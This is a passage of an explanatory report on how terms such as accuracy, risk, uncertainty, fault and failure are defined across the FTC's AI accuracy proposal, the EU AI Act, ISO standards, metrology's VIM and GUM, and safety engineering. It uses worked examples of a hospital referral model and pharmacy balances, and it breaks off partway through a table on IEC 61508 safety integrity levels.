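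Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's proposal as calling a company's motives "irrelevant" and reports that the agency would not accept compliance with a state law as a defense. Where a state law requires what the FTC considers deception, the agency argues that federal law overrides it. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which exposed AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its original rules before the proposal.

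The FTC's proposed policy uses "accuracy" in an unusual sense. It concerns whether companies are honest about what they designed their systems to do, and the FTC generally excuses hallucinations as a limit of the technology. A chatbot that gets a third of its facts wrong because it is a poor chatbot would raise little concern, while one that gets 2% wrong because its developer secretly adjusted it could break the law.

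Critics object that the policy still needs a standard of accuracy, and that none exists for a general-purpose model. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) accept that "accuracy" makes sense for a medical classifier, where experts have labeled the right answers. They consider the term less clear for software that ranks job applicants, and incoherent for a language model as a whole. Individual facts in a model's answer can be right or wrong, they write, but calling the model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

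*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) describes how lawyers at the firm ZwillGen asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three models named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one chose Albert Einstein as the third and the other two chose Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong, so an enforcer could not easily tell which model was deliberately giving a worse answer. ZwillGen also argues that a model has no natural, accurate state for a developer to tamper with, because its accuracy comes from deliberate training.

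That last argument does not answer the FTC's strongest point. A company can make thousands of legitimate design choices and still lie about one of them. If a company promises that its shopping assistant gives impartial advice, but the assistant secretly favors products from businesses that pay for it, the company is misleading users. The FTC could pursue that case by comparing the promise with the assistant's design, without a general theory of accuracy.

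The critics' case is much stronger where the agency treats correcting bias as a loss of accuracy. Suppose the clerks at the hospital in the referral example often gave too little urgency to patients who needed an interpreter. A model trained on their decisions would copy the mistake, and the company might adjust the model to correct it. The adjustment would make the model less accurate when measured against the clerks' decisions, but more accurate when measured against senior doctors' judgments. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise rejects the idea that removing bias necessarily makes a system less accurate.

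Some critics worry more about the FTC's power to decide what counts as accurate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that the FTC's policy would violate the First Amendment, and that a future commission could use it against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science. The R Street Institute, in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the FTC's concern about a patchwork of state laws but opposes federal policing of what AI systems write.

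There is more agreement about specific claims. Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from deception law, and cites earlier FTC cases over claims about AI performance, including one against DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer". ZwillGen wants the FTC to keep asking companies what they claim and whether they can prove it. This approach lets a company choose its own measure of accuracy but holds the company to that measure.

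The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 7 and took comments until July 31. No final version had appeared by early December 2026. A final statement would not have the force of law, but it would tell companies how the agency intends to apply the law it already enforces.

### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

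The European Union's AI Act uses "accuracy" to mean measured performance. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as AI used in hiring or critical infrastructure. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must include the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

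The requirement to name the metric matters because a single accuracy figure can hide the most important errors. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 letters in a test are urgent. One model never marks a letter as urgent but sorts all the others correctly, so it is right on 1,960 letters, or 98%. A second model finds 38 of the urgent letters but wrongly marks 100 others as urgent, so it is right on 1,898 letters, or 94.9%. The first model has the higher accuracy but would be much worse for the hospital, because it misses every urgent letter. The share of urgent letters found would show this difference, at 0% for the first model and 95% for the second.

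Article 15 gives buyers declared figures to check, but it does not fix the metric or the appropriate level for every product, so two providers' figures can still be hard to compare. The FTC's proposal concerns what the developer was trying to achieve, and it would apply to systems well outside the Act's high-risk category.

A company could satisfy one regulator and not the other. If it declared a low but honest accuracy figure for its hiring system, it might satisfy the FTC and still fail Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A company that adjusted its system to reduce discrimination and declared a good accuracy figure in the instructions could still face questions from the FTC if it had not prominently told American customers about the adjustment.

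### What "risk" means in law and in ISO standards

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. This is close to the safety engineers' definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in any organization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition suits a finance director or a project manager, who has to think about missed deadlines and exchange rates as well as accidents.

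The referral company would get different lists of risks from the two definitions.

| What might happen | A risk under the AI Act? | A risk under ISO 31000? |
|---|---|---|
| The model puts a heart patient in the routine group | Yes | Only if it affects one of the company's objectives |
| The model gives too little urgency to patients who need an interpreter | Yes | Only if it affects one of the company's objectives |
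| The hospital cancels its contract | No | Yes |
| Twice as many hospitals as expected buy the model | No | Yes, because the effect can be good |

Even when both lists contain the same event, the company may weigh it differently in each. Suppose the company expects missorted letters to cost it £40,000 a year in compensation, and a safeguard against them would cost £60,000. A manager considering only financial objectives would accept the risk. Under the AI Act, the company must judge whether the remaining danger to patients is acceptable, and saving money does not reduce that danger.

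A company using ISO 31000 can adopt "no avoidable harm to patients" as an objective, and the standard would then cover patients. A careful company would do this, but the standard leaves the choice to the company, while the law does not. A regulator therefore can't tell from a statement that a company "manages AI risk according to ISO 31000" whether it considered the harms that the law is about.

The same caution applies to other ISO standards offered as evidence of compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, treats risk much as ISO 31000 does. A company certified to it will have useful material for a regulator, such as a risk register, records of who made each decision, and test results. The company would still have to remove risks that concern only its own business from the register, add missing harms to other people, and decide again which risks are acceptable. An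 authority that accepted the certificate as proof of legal compliance would be making much the same mistake as a buyer who treats a certificate for an organization as one for a product.

EU law gives a special legal effect to "harmonized standards", which are European standards that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its request for AI standards, the Commission identifies these as the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include risk management and accuracy.

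The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before the standard can create a presumption of conformity. That review is a chance to catch a word such as "risk" that was borrowed from another standard where it means something different. Following ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 42001 does not create the presumption, so a provider who relies on them has to show, article by article, how its evidence meets the law.

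### The current EU timetable

The EU had planned to apply most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but postponed them that July with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives standards bodies time to publish the standards that providers are supposed to follow.

| Date | Change |
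|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | National market surveillance authorities gain enforcement powers |
| October 14, 2026 | EN 18286 becomes applicable as a harmonized standard |
| December 2, 2027 | The main duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | The main duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the longer deadlines for high-risk systems are the most significant change for most businesses.

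The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on July 12, 2026, and the European Commission cited it in a decision in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives companies a clearer way to show conformity with the EU AI Act, especially Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

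A company that follows EN 18286 has evidence about how it organizes its work, but it still has to show under Article 15 that its model is accurate enough. If a supplier tells a hospital in December 2026 that its high-risk system is "AI Act compliant", the supplier may mean only that it has prepared for duties that have not begun. The hospital should ask which articles the supplier means and what evidence it has for each.

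### Wording, missing evidence and dishonesty

People can easily blame a vague word for harm that has another cause. One way to check whether the word caused the harm is to ask what would have happened if the seller had defined it precisely and changed nothing else.

Suppose a hospital buys software advertised as having less than one severe hallucination per 100,000, and a patient receives the wrong medicine because a doctor trusted one of its summaries. The company could have gone wrong in several ways, which call for different remedies.

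| What the company did | Main cause | Would a published definition have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| It checked enough statements to support a rate per statement, but the hospital assumed the rate was per summary | Wording | Yes, if the hospital read it |
| It defined the rate clearly but checked only 2,000 summaries | Missing evidence | Not by itself; the company needed to check far more |
| It found 12 severe hallucinations and left them out of the count | Dishonesty | Not by itself; someone needed access to the records |
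| It defined, tested and reported the rate correctly | None of the three; rare errors still happen | No |

In the second case, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 150 per 100,000, so the company has no basis for its claim even if it defines "severe" well. In the last case, the hospital may still share the blame, for instance if it let doctors rely on summaries without checking the prescription.

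None of the real evidence clearly distinguishes between these causes. The UK survey did not look for harm, and the Pieces settlement did not establish whether the original problem was the wording, the evidence or something worse. In the FTC dispute, the two sides disagree about what accuracy is, and many of the agency's critics would still object to the policy even if both sides agreed on a definition.

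Precise wording can also help indirectly against missing evidence and dishonesty. A company that has never defined "severe" can decide after an accident that the error was only moderate and stand by its claim. If it has published a definition, a unit and a sample size, a hospital can count the errors it sees and compare them with the claim. Massachusetts's attorney general warned companies in April 2024, according to Law360, that they can break the state's consumer law by misrepresenting the reliability of an AI system. Misrepresentation is much easier to prove against a company that has committed to one meaning of "reliable".

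## How metrology built a shared vocabulary

A pharmacist can rely on the words in a balance's calibration certificate far more than a hospital manager can on those in an AI brochure. Laboratories in most countries use "error", "uncertainty" and "traceable" in the same technical senses. Metrologists, who study measurement and maintain its standards, took decades to agree on those senses and still argue about some of them.

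Metrologists agreed on units long before they agreed on terms. In 1875, 17 countries signed the Metre Convention, which created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. The first international vocabulary of metrology appeared in 1984. Until then, a chemist and an engineer could both report a mass in grams and still mean different things by the "accuracy" of the result.

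Slides from AIST, a Japanese national research institute, give three reasons for the vocabulary: technical terms differ from everyday words, and terms also differ between fields and between languages. The slides also cite trade barriers as a reason for the companion guide on uncertainty. If an exporter's laboratory and an importer's laboratory express the uncertainty in their results differently, the importer can't easily tell whether the results conflict, and may insist on testing the goods again.

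### The vocabulary and its companion guide

Metrologists call the International Vocabulary of Metrology the VIM, from its French initials. *An overview of the VIM4 2CD* (Mari, 2023), a set of slides by one of the people revising the VIM, dates the second edition to 1993 and the third to 2007, with corrections in 2012. Quality Magazine notes that the third edition was the first to cover measurements in chemistry and laboratory medicine, so those fields joined more than 20 years after the vocabulary began.

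The companion guide is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. *What is measurement uncertainty?* (Mari, Brown and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 1977, when the committee that supervises the BIPM recognized that countries had no agreed way to express uncertainty and asked the bureau to work on the problem with national laboratories. The GUM came out 16 years later. It defines uncertainty and gives rules for calculating it, so two laboratories that follow the rules should get similar figures from the same data.

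A joint committee, the JCGM, has existed since 1997 to look after these documents. BIPM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM)* explains that the committee took them over from an ISO advisory group and has one working group for each. Its eight members are:

- the BIPM and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which are intergovernmental
- the standards bodies ISO and IEC
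- the international unions for chemistry (IUPAC) and physics (IUPAP), and the federation for laboratory medicine (IFCC)
- ILAC, which represents the bodies that accredit laboratories

Many of the organizations that would have to use the terms therefore help define them. The committee decides by consensus, which requires that no important interest remains opposed on a substantial issue but doesn't require unanimity. That rule makes the documents widely acceptable and slow to change.

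### Definitions that fit together

The definitions in the VIM build on each other. Wherever a defined term appears in another entry, a reader should be able to replace it with its definition without creating a contradiction or a circular definition. Terminologists call this the substitution principle.

In the third edition of the VIM, for example, accuracy means how closely a measured value agrees with a true value of the *measurand*, which is the *quantity* that someone intends to measure. A quantity is a *property* of a phenomenon, body or substance that has a magnitude someone can express as a number and a reference, such as 100 grams. If we substitute these definitions, accuracy becomes how closely a measured value agrees with a true value of the property that someone intends to measure. The chain of definitions has to end somewhere, and the VIM leaves "property" and a few other basic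 words, such as "system" and "device", undefined.

This discipline would be useful for AI. A seller who advertises an accurate referral model would first have to name the measurand, which might be the urgency the clerks assigned or the urgency two senior doctors would assign. Applying the principle would also have exposed the AI standards committee's mistake of combining a definition of "safety" from one document with a definition of "risk" from another.

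The disadvantage is that changing one entry requires changing others. When the VIM's working group considered a broader definition of "measurement" for the fourth edition, it found that more than 20 other entries would need significant revision.

### Ten weighings of a 100 g mass

Suppose a hospital pharmacy owns a metal mass that a calibration laboratory has certified as 100.000 g, with a standard uncertainty of 0.005 g. A technician weighs it five times on each of two balances. The figures are invented.

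| Weighing | Balance A | Balance B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.51 g | 99.7 g |
| 2 | 100.49 g | 100.4 g |
| 3 | 100.50 g | 100.1 g |
| 4 | 100.52 g | 99.6 g |
| 5 | 100.48 g | 100.2 g |
| Average | 100.50 g | 100.0 g |
| Standard deviation | 0.016 g | 0.34 g |

The *error* of a reading is the measured value minus a reference value, here the certified 100.000 g. Balance A's first reading has an error of +0.51 g, and balance B's has an error of −0.3 g.

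*Trueness* is how close the average of infinitely many readings would be to the reference value. Balance B seems truer because its average is exactly right, but its readings scatter so much that an average of five could easily be off by 0.15 g, so the exact match is partly luck.

*Precision* is how closely repeated readings agree with each other, whether or not they are right. Balance A is more precise, with a standard deviation about 21 times smaller.

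*Accuracy* is how close a measured value is to the true value. Balance B's worst reading is 0.4 g off and balance A's best is 0.48 g off, so every reading from B is more accurate than any from A, even though B is less precise. In the VIM, a measurement can be more or less accurate, but accuracy has no numerical value. A metrologist would not call balance A "99.5% accurate", whereas AI developers routinely use "accuracy" to mean the percentage of correct answers.

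The pharmacy should still prefer balance A. Once the technician knows that it reads 0.50 g too high, she can subtract 0.50 g from every reading and get very good results. She can't correct balance B this way, because it sometimes reads too high and sometimes too low.

*Uncertainty* describes how much doubt remains about a result. Suppose the technician now weighs an unknown object once on balance A, reads 100.73 g, and corrects this to 100.23 g. She doesn't know the object's true mass, so she can't calculate the error. She can estimate the uncertainty from three sources:

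- scatter of a single reading: 0.016 g
- doubt about the 0.50 g correction, which rests on five readings: 0.016 / √5 ≈ 0.007 g
- doubt about the certified mass: 0.005 g

If the sources are independent, she squares the three figures, adds them and takes the square root:

√(0.016² + 0.007² + 0.005²) ≈ 0.018 g

This is the combined standard uncertainty. Laboratories often double it to get an interval that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Five readings give only a rough idea of the scatter, so a multiplier of about 2.8 is safer here and gives an interval of 0.05 g on either side. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual form for reporting a result as *y ± U*, where *y* is the measured value and *U* the expanded uncertainty. The technician would report 100.23 ± 0.05 g and state the level of confidence.

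A result can have zero error and still have a large uncertainty. If balance B happened to show exactly 100.0 g for the certified mass, that reading would have zero error, but the technician would have no more reason than before to trust the next one.

The VIM also distinguishes two kinds of precision. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same people use the same equipment and procedure in the same place over a short time. Reproducibility is agreement when the place, the people and the equipment differ. AI evaluators have trouble with both. The 23 identical runs with widely varying scores had poor repeatability, while the three evaluation packages that disagreed about one model had poor reproducibility. A laboratory could improve repeatability by averaging more runs, but this would not improve reproducibility.

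Mari points out that nobody can evaluate accuracy or trueness as the third edition of the VIM defines them, because that would require knowing a true value exactly or taking an infinite number of readings. Error can be evaluated, because it needs only a reference value. In practice, the pharmacy treats its certified mass as the true value and five readings as enough.

### What gives the words force

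For 100 g in one pharmacy to equal 100 g in another, the pharmacies need metrological traceability as well as shared definitions. Traceability is a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. Each pharmacy checks its balance against a certified mass. An accredited laboratory has compared that mass with a more accurate one, which a national metrology institute has compared with its own standard. That standard is traceable to the definition of the kilogram.

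The chain works because the upper links add much less uncertainty than the lower ones. Suppose the national standard has an uncertainty of 0.00005 g, the comparison with the laboratory's mass adds 0.0005 g, and the comparison with the pharmacy's mass adds 0.005 g. The combined uncertainty is √(0.00005² + 0.0005² + 0.005²), or about 0.00503 g, which is about half a percent more than the last comparison contributes alone.

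The national institutes also need checking. World Metrology Day (2026), a message from the BIPM and the OIML, explains that they take part in comparisons coordinated by the BIPM or regional organizations. In a typical comparison, several institutes measure the same object and report their results with uncertainties. If one institute reports 100.0002 ± 0.0001 g and another reports 100.0006 ± 0.0001 g, at least one of them has probably overlooked something, even if both followed the GUM carefully.

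The kilogram shows why these checks are necessary. In 2019, governments replaced a metal cylinder near Paris with a definition based on a fixed constant of nature. Each institute has to build an experiment to turn that definition into an actual mass. These experiments can disagree even though the definition is shared, so the institutes still have to compare their results.

Comparisons can also reveal that laboratories are using different definitions. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, gives the example of "linewidth", the width of a tiny ridge on a chip. The ridge may be wider at the bottom than at the top, so the word could mean the width at the top, the width at the bottom or some average. Different instruments can each measure one of these correctly and report different values under the same name. National institutes try to prevent this by agreeing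 before a comparison on the measurand, the exact quantity to be measured, and correcting for any difference between it and what their instruments measure. AI laboratories have the same problem when one tests "robustness" with typing errors and another with paraphrases, but they seldom agree on a definition beforehand.

Under a 1999 arrangement, national metrology institutes recognize each other's calibration certificates for measurements in which they have shown competence. Accreditation bodies have a similar arrangement for the laboratories they accredit, so a buyer in one country can accept a test report from another without repeating the test.

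Accreditation also makes the vocabulary nearly mandatory. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, cites the VIM as a document whose content forms part of its requirements, according to *Normative References*, a summary of the relevant clause. An assessor visiting the pharmacy's calibration laboratory can ask to see its uncertainty calculation and the certificates in its traceability chain. A laboratory that calls its measurements traceable only because it bought a good balance risks losing its accreditation.

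The law also covers some measurements. National legal metrology authorities control instruments such as shop scales and fuel pumps, and World Metrology Day describes how the OIML writes recommendations to keep those authorities' requirements similar.

AI evaluation has little like this. The two laboratories that tested the referral model had no common reference for the "correct group", so they could have used the VIM's vocabulary perfectly and still reported 99.9% and 71%.

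### How many people use the documents

The joint committee tried to find out how widely the VIM and the GUM are used at its meeting in January 2026. The minutes, JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), record that 454 ISO standards refer to the VIM and 747 to the GUM. Members also reported sales, views and downloads.

| Measure of use | VIM | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards that refer to it | 454 | 747 |
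| Copies sold or downloaded through ISO since 2014, including related documents | 348 | 995 |
| Views on the BIPM website in 2025, main document | 3,981 | 6,874 |
| Downloads from the OIML website in 2025, main document | 2,619 | 4,895 |

Walter Bich, who leads the GUM working group, recalled that the request for figures came from members whose national institutes were short of money. Staff at those institutes increasingly have to justify the time they spend writing guides.

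Several members thought the figures were too low. Richard Brown of IUPAP said that national institutes use both documents every day without formally citing them, and that anyone can download them free from several websites. Luca Mari of the IEC added that most of the VIM is also in Electropedia, and that the IEC's figures don't include Electropedia's readers. Stephen Ellison of IUPAC suggested following the trend instead of relying on the absolute numbers.

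These are reasonable objections, but the figures could also exaggerate the documents' influence. A standard can cite the VIM and still use "accuracy" loosely. People also misquote definitions they mean to follow. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* attributes to the VIM a definition of uncertainty that mixes the VIM's wording with the GUM's. The two are close enough that no reader would calculate a different number, but the misquotation would still count as a success in a tally of citations. The figures also don't show whether laboratories became more accurate. The best evidence on that comes from medical laboratories that compared results before and after standardizing their tests.

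### Negotiating the fourth edition

The working group for the VIM circulated a first draft of the fourth edition in 2021, which drew more than 1,500 comments, and a second in 2023, which drew more than 750. The committee mistakenly doubled the second figure in its minutes and had to correct it.

The working group replies to each comment, and some exchanges are very detailed. In a file of comments on the first draft that BIPM published, IUPAC objected that the definition of measurement uncertainty did not specify which "information" it referred to, and asked whether this included the information people used to choose their lunch. The convenor partly agreed and pointed to explanations in the notes. IUPAC also wanted to delete the word "parameter", but the convenor kept it for consistency with the third edition and the GUM.

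That word became central to a larger dispute. The third edition defines measurement uncertainty as a "non-negative parameter characterizing the dispersion of the quantity values" attributed to a measurand, based on the information used. In the pharmacy example, the parameter could be the standard uncertainty of 0.018 g. The GUM working group wanted to replace this definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement".

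In *Measurement uncertainty*, Bich (2025) gave two reasons for changing the definition. The existing definition is so close to that of *standard* uncertainty, which is one way of expressing uncertainty, that people can confuse the two. It is also too narrow for modern measurements, which may involve several quantities at once or an AI model. Earlier slides from his institute, INRiM (2022), distinguish uncertainty, which they treat as a state of mind, from any measure of it, such as 0.018 g.

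In *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, Possolo (2025) traces the proposal's wording to guidance he wrote for NIST in 2015, and its inspiration to a beginner's guide that Stephanie Bell wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1999. He also discusses the worry that the word "doubt" reflects badly on laboratories, especially medical ones. For example, a patient may be troubled to hear that the hospital has doubts about her blood test.

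Mari and colleagues, six members of the VIM working group, published a reply in December 2025. They objected that the new wording would turn uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one. They also argued that it brings back the idea of a single true value, which the GUM had deliberately avoided because nobody can know that value, and that many everyday measurands have no single value. They would keep uncertainty mathematical and broaden "parameter" to "mathematical entity", which would cover the newer kinds of measurement without implying that everyone who used the old definition was wrong.

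The joke about psychologists is the weakest part of the case against defining uncertainty as doubt. In a background note, JCGM accompanied the proposed definition with notes explaining that a probability distribution can describe the doubt fully and a standard uncertainty can summarize it, so the technician would still write 0.018 g in her calculation. The VIM's substitution principle also gives the new definition some support. "Doubt expressed as a standard deviation" makes better sense than "a parameter expressed as a standard deviation", because a standard deviation is already a parameter.

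The objection about single values is stronger. The ridge on the chip has no single width until somebody specifies where to measure it, and even then its edges are rough. The proposed definition refers to "the value of the measurand" as if there were always only one. The committee dropped the word "true" from the phrase because it considered the word redundant, but that doesn't remove the assumption.

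The pharmacy gets 100.23 ± 0.05 g under either definition. The disagreement matters more within the vocabulary, because so many other entries depend on this one.

### A webinar, a retreat and a ballot

On July 2, 2025, the committee presented the new definition in a webinar. BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025) reports more than 2,000 participants across Zoom, YouTube and LinkedIn, but the January 2026 minutes give about 900. BIPM expected the definition to appear in the next draft.

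About 450 people answered two questions during the webinar. Two-thirds favored including the new definition, and half said they needed more justification before forming an opinion. If the same 450 people answered both questions, at least 75 must have supported the definition while saying they couldn't yet judge it. The committee concluded that the questions may have confused people.

The working groups were also unclear about their own position. The webinar's background note stated that both had agreed on the new definition, but according to the January 2026 minutes, they had agreed on ten related entries and not on "measurement uncertainty" itself. The minutes also record that a significant number of VIM group members thought the webinar had been one-sided. The group promised the community more information but was slow to prepare it, and finally kept the old definition so that the rest of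 the draft could move forward.

Keeping the old wording was probably the right decision. It has known faults, but laboratories have worked with it for 30 years, and Mari and colleagues found no clear evidence that it causes difficulties for most users.

The fourth edition also has a chapter on nominal properties, a subject that matters more for AI. These properties have categories without any order, such as blood groups, and "measurement" in the third edition doesn't cover them. The referral model's three groups are ordered from urgent to routine, so the VIM can treat urgency as an ordinal quantity. A model that sent letters to cardiology or dermatology would be assigning a nominal property. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) reported that metrologists had not agreed on how to express uncertainty about such categories, or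 on whether "measurement" should include them. The working group based the new chapter mainly on a 2018 vocabulary for clinical laboratories. The GUM group held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and afterwards wanted terms that metrologists and AI researchers could share.

In January 2026, the committee decided to send the fourth edition to its eight members for a six-month vote. If they accept it, the working group will consider only editorial corrections before publication and save substantial technical comments for a later edition. ISO and IEC put the draft to their national members from April 21 to July 14, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*. As of early December, the committee doesn't appear to have announced a result.

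Approval would apply the new definitions to many accredited laboratories at once. ISO/IEC 17025 cites the VIM without a year, which means the latest edition, so that standard would not need to be revised.

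## How safety engineering built a shared vocabulary

Like metrologists, who needed words for how good a measurement is, engineers who build computers, railways and chemical plants needed words for how things go wrong. Computer scientists developed their terms mainly in research papers, while electrical engineers developed theirs in international standards. One of those standards, IEC 61508, also ties its terms to numbers and requirements.

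### The dependability taxonomy

People worried about mistakes in computation long before electronic computers existed. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell) quotes an 1834 article that advised having "separate and independent computers" (then people) do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. The first electronic computers had such unreliable parts that engineers built in spare copies and error checks, and a research field grew up around these techniques.

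In 1980, two groups of researchers on fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee on terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and in 1985 the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie combined the ideas into one set of concepts. He then led work on a 1992 book that defined the terms in English, French, German, Italian and Japanese.

A much fuller version appeared in 2004, when Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, tried to document "a minimum consensus" among specialists. They define dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. A second definition gives a way to decide whether a system qualifies: its failures must not be more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A dependable system can therefore fail now and then. Dependability has five attributes:

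- **Availability:** the system is ready to work correctly when someone needs it.
- **Reliability:** it keeps working correctly without interruption.
- **Safety:** it causes no catastrophe for its users or surroundings.
- **Integrity:** nobody and nothing alters it improperly.
- **Maintainability:** people can repair and change it.

Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. The taxonomy classes robustness as a secondary attribute, meaning dependability when problems have causes outside the system. This is yet another position for robustness, which ISO/IEC 25059 puts under reliability.

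Avižienis and colleagues also compared dependability with trustworthiness and two other umbrella terms. They concluded that all four had essentially the same goals, and complained about the "unnecessarily confusing" habit of giving new names to old concepts. They acknowledged that specialists had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability or security, so the taxonomy gives conceptual definitions but not operational ones.

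### From a typing mistake to a missed patient

In the taxonomy, a *fault* causes an *error*, and an error may cause a *failure*. In an invented example, the hospital's referral software cuts off any text beyond a maximum length before passing a letter to the model. The programmer meant to set the maximum at 40,000 characters but typed 4,000.

1. The wrong maximum in the code is a fault. It stays dormant as long as every letter is short, perhaps for months.
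2. A family doctor sends a letter of 5,200 characters, which activates the fault. The copy in the computer's memory now lacks the last 1,200 characters, and this incorrect state is an error.
3. The missing text mentions that the patient has been coughing up blood. The model sees only a mild cough and puts the letter in the routine group. The hospital has now received a wrong result, which is a failure.

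If the missing text had contained only the doctor's opening hours, the error would have caused no failure. The chain can also continue, because one component's failure is a fault in the larger system. The misplaced letter is a fault in the hospital's procedure for seeing patients, and a nurse who spots it can stop the hospital from failing the patient.

Keeping "fault", "error" and "failure" separate helps people interpret evidence. Programmers can find the fault by reading the code, even if no long letter has ever arrived. A log of shortened letters would show the errors. Counting misplaced letters shows only the failures. A company that truthfully reports "no failures in six months" may therefore still be selling software with a dangerous fault.

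Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. If the specification had set the maximum at 4,000, the misplaced letter would still count as a failure, and the fault would be in the specification. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable", because people may disagree about what the system was supposed to do.

### Different orders for the same words

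Other engineers order the three words differently. Khlaaf follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary of systems and software engineering, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. There, "error" includes human actions that produce an incorrect result, so the programmer's typing mistake is an error and the wrong maximum in the code is the resulting fault.

The IEC's vocabulary reflects its origins in equipment that wears out. Electropedia's *failure* (2017) defines a failure as a loss of ability to perform as required. Electropedia's *fault* (2015) defines a fault as an "inability to perform as required, due to an internal state", and adds that a fault results from a failure of the item or from a deficiency at an earlier stage, such as design. If a fan's bearing breaks, the break is the failure, and the fan's inability to turn afterwards is the fault. The definition of failure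 fits the referral software poorly, because the software could never read long letters and so did not lose the ability to do so.

IEC 61508 has its own definitions, which the OPC Foundation, an industrial automation group, reproduces in its online reference. The standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce or end a unit's ability to perform a required function. Its definition of failure also covers a unit operating in any way other than as required, so it includes the misplaced letter.

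| Source | Meaning of "fault" | Typical order |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | The cause of an error | Fault, error, failure |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, as Khlaaf uses it | The manifestation of an error in software | Error, fault, failure |
| IEC vocabulary | Inability to perform as required, due to an internal state | Failure, then fault; or design deficiency, fault, error |
| IEC 61508 | An abnormal condition that may reduce or end an ability | Fault, failure; an error may also lead to a failure |

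Much of the disagreement comes from the word "error", which can mean a person's mistake or a machine's incorrect state. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell themselves describe "an error by a programmer" that leads to a fault. Writing "mistake" for the person and "error" for the machine would remove most of the conflict between the first two rows. That change would not reconcile either row with the IEC vocabulary, where a fault can be the state that follows a failure. So a supplier's record of "40 faults" could mean 40 flaws in a program or 40 occasions when equipment stopped working.

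The IEC does try to keep its standards consistent. The dependability part of its *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary (IEV)* (2015) replaced a 1990 edition after a thorough revision. The committee rewrote the definition of "item" so that readers could substitute it for the word wherever it appears, as metrologists do with their definitions. Other IEC committees are supposed to use the vocabulary wherever applicable, but its definitions apply only in standards that cite or include them, so a committee can still keep a definition that suits its own work.

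### From a hazard to a number

IEC 61508 is the international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that switches off an electric motor before it overheats provides functional safety, whereas insulation that withstands the heat provides another kind of safety (IEC, 2004). According to the IEC's guide, IEC 61508 can cover decision-support tools if their wrong results affect safety, so the standard could be relevant to the referral model.

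The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning.

1. **Hazard:** the blade could injure a worker who lifts the cover while it is still turning.
2. **Tolerable risk:** the assessors consider how bad the injury could be and how often workers lift the cover. A possible amputation on a machine that workers open many times a day calls for more protection than a possible bruise on one that they open less than once a month.
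3. **Safety function:** when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must switch off and the brake must stop the blade within one second.
4. **Integrity level:** the function must work with a specified degree of certainty. In the example, the level is SIL 2, where SIL stands for "safety integrity level".
5. **Evidence:** the engineers must show that the switch, circuit, motor and brake together achieve that level.

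Assessors work out the level for a particular machine from the risk. The standard does not dictate it, as Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* explains in text from the IEC. Each level corresponds to a range of failure rates. For functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the range gives the average chance of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed. For functions that act often or continuously, it gives the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

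| Level | Occasional use: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
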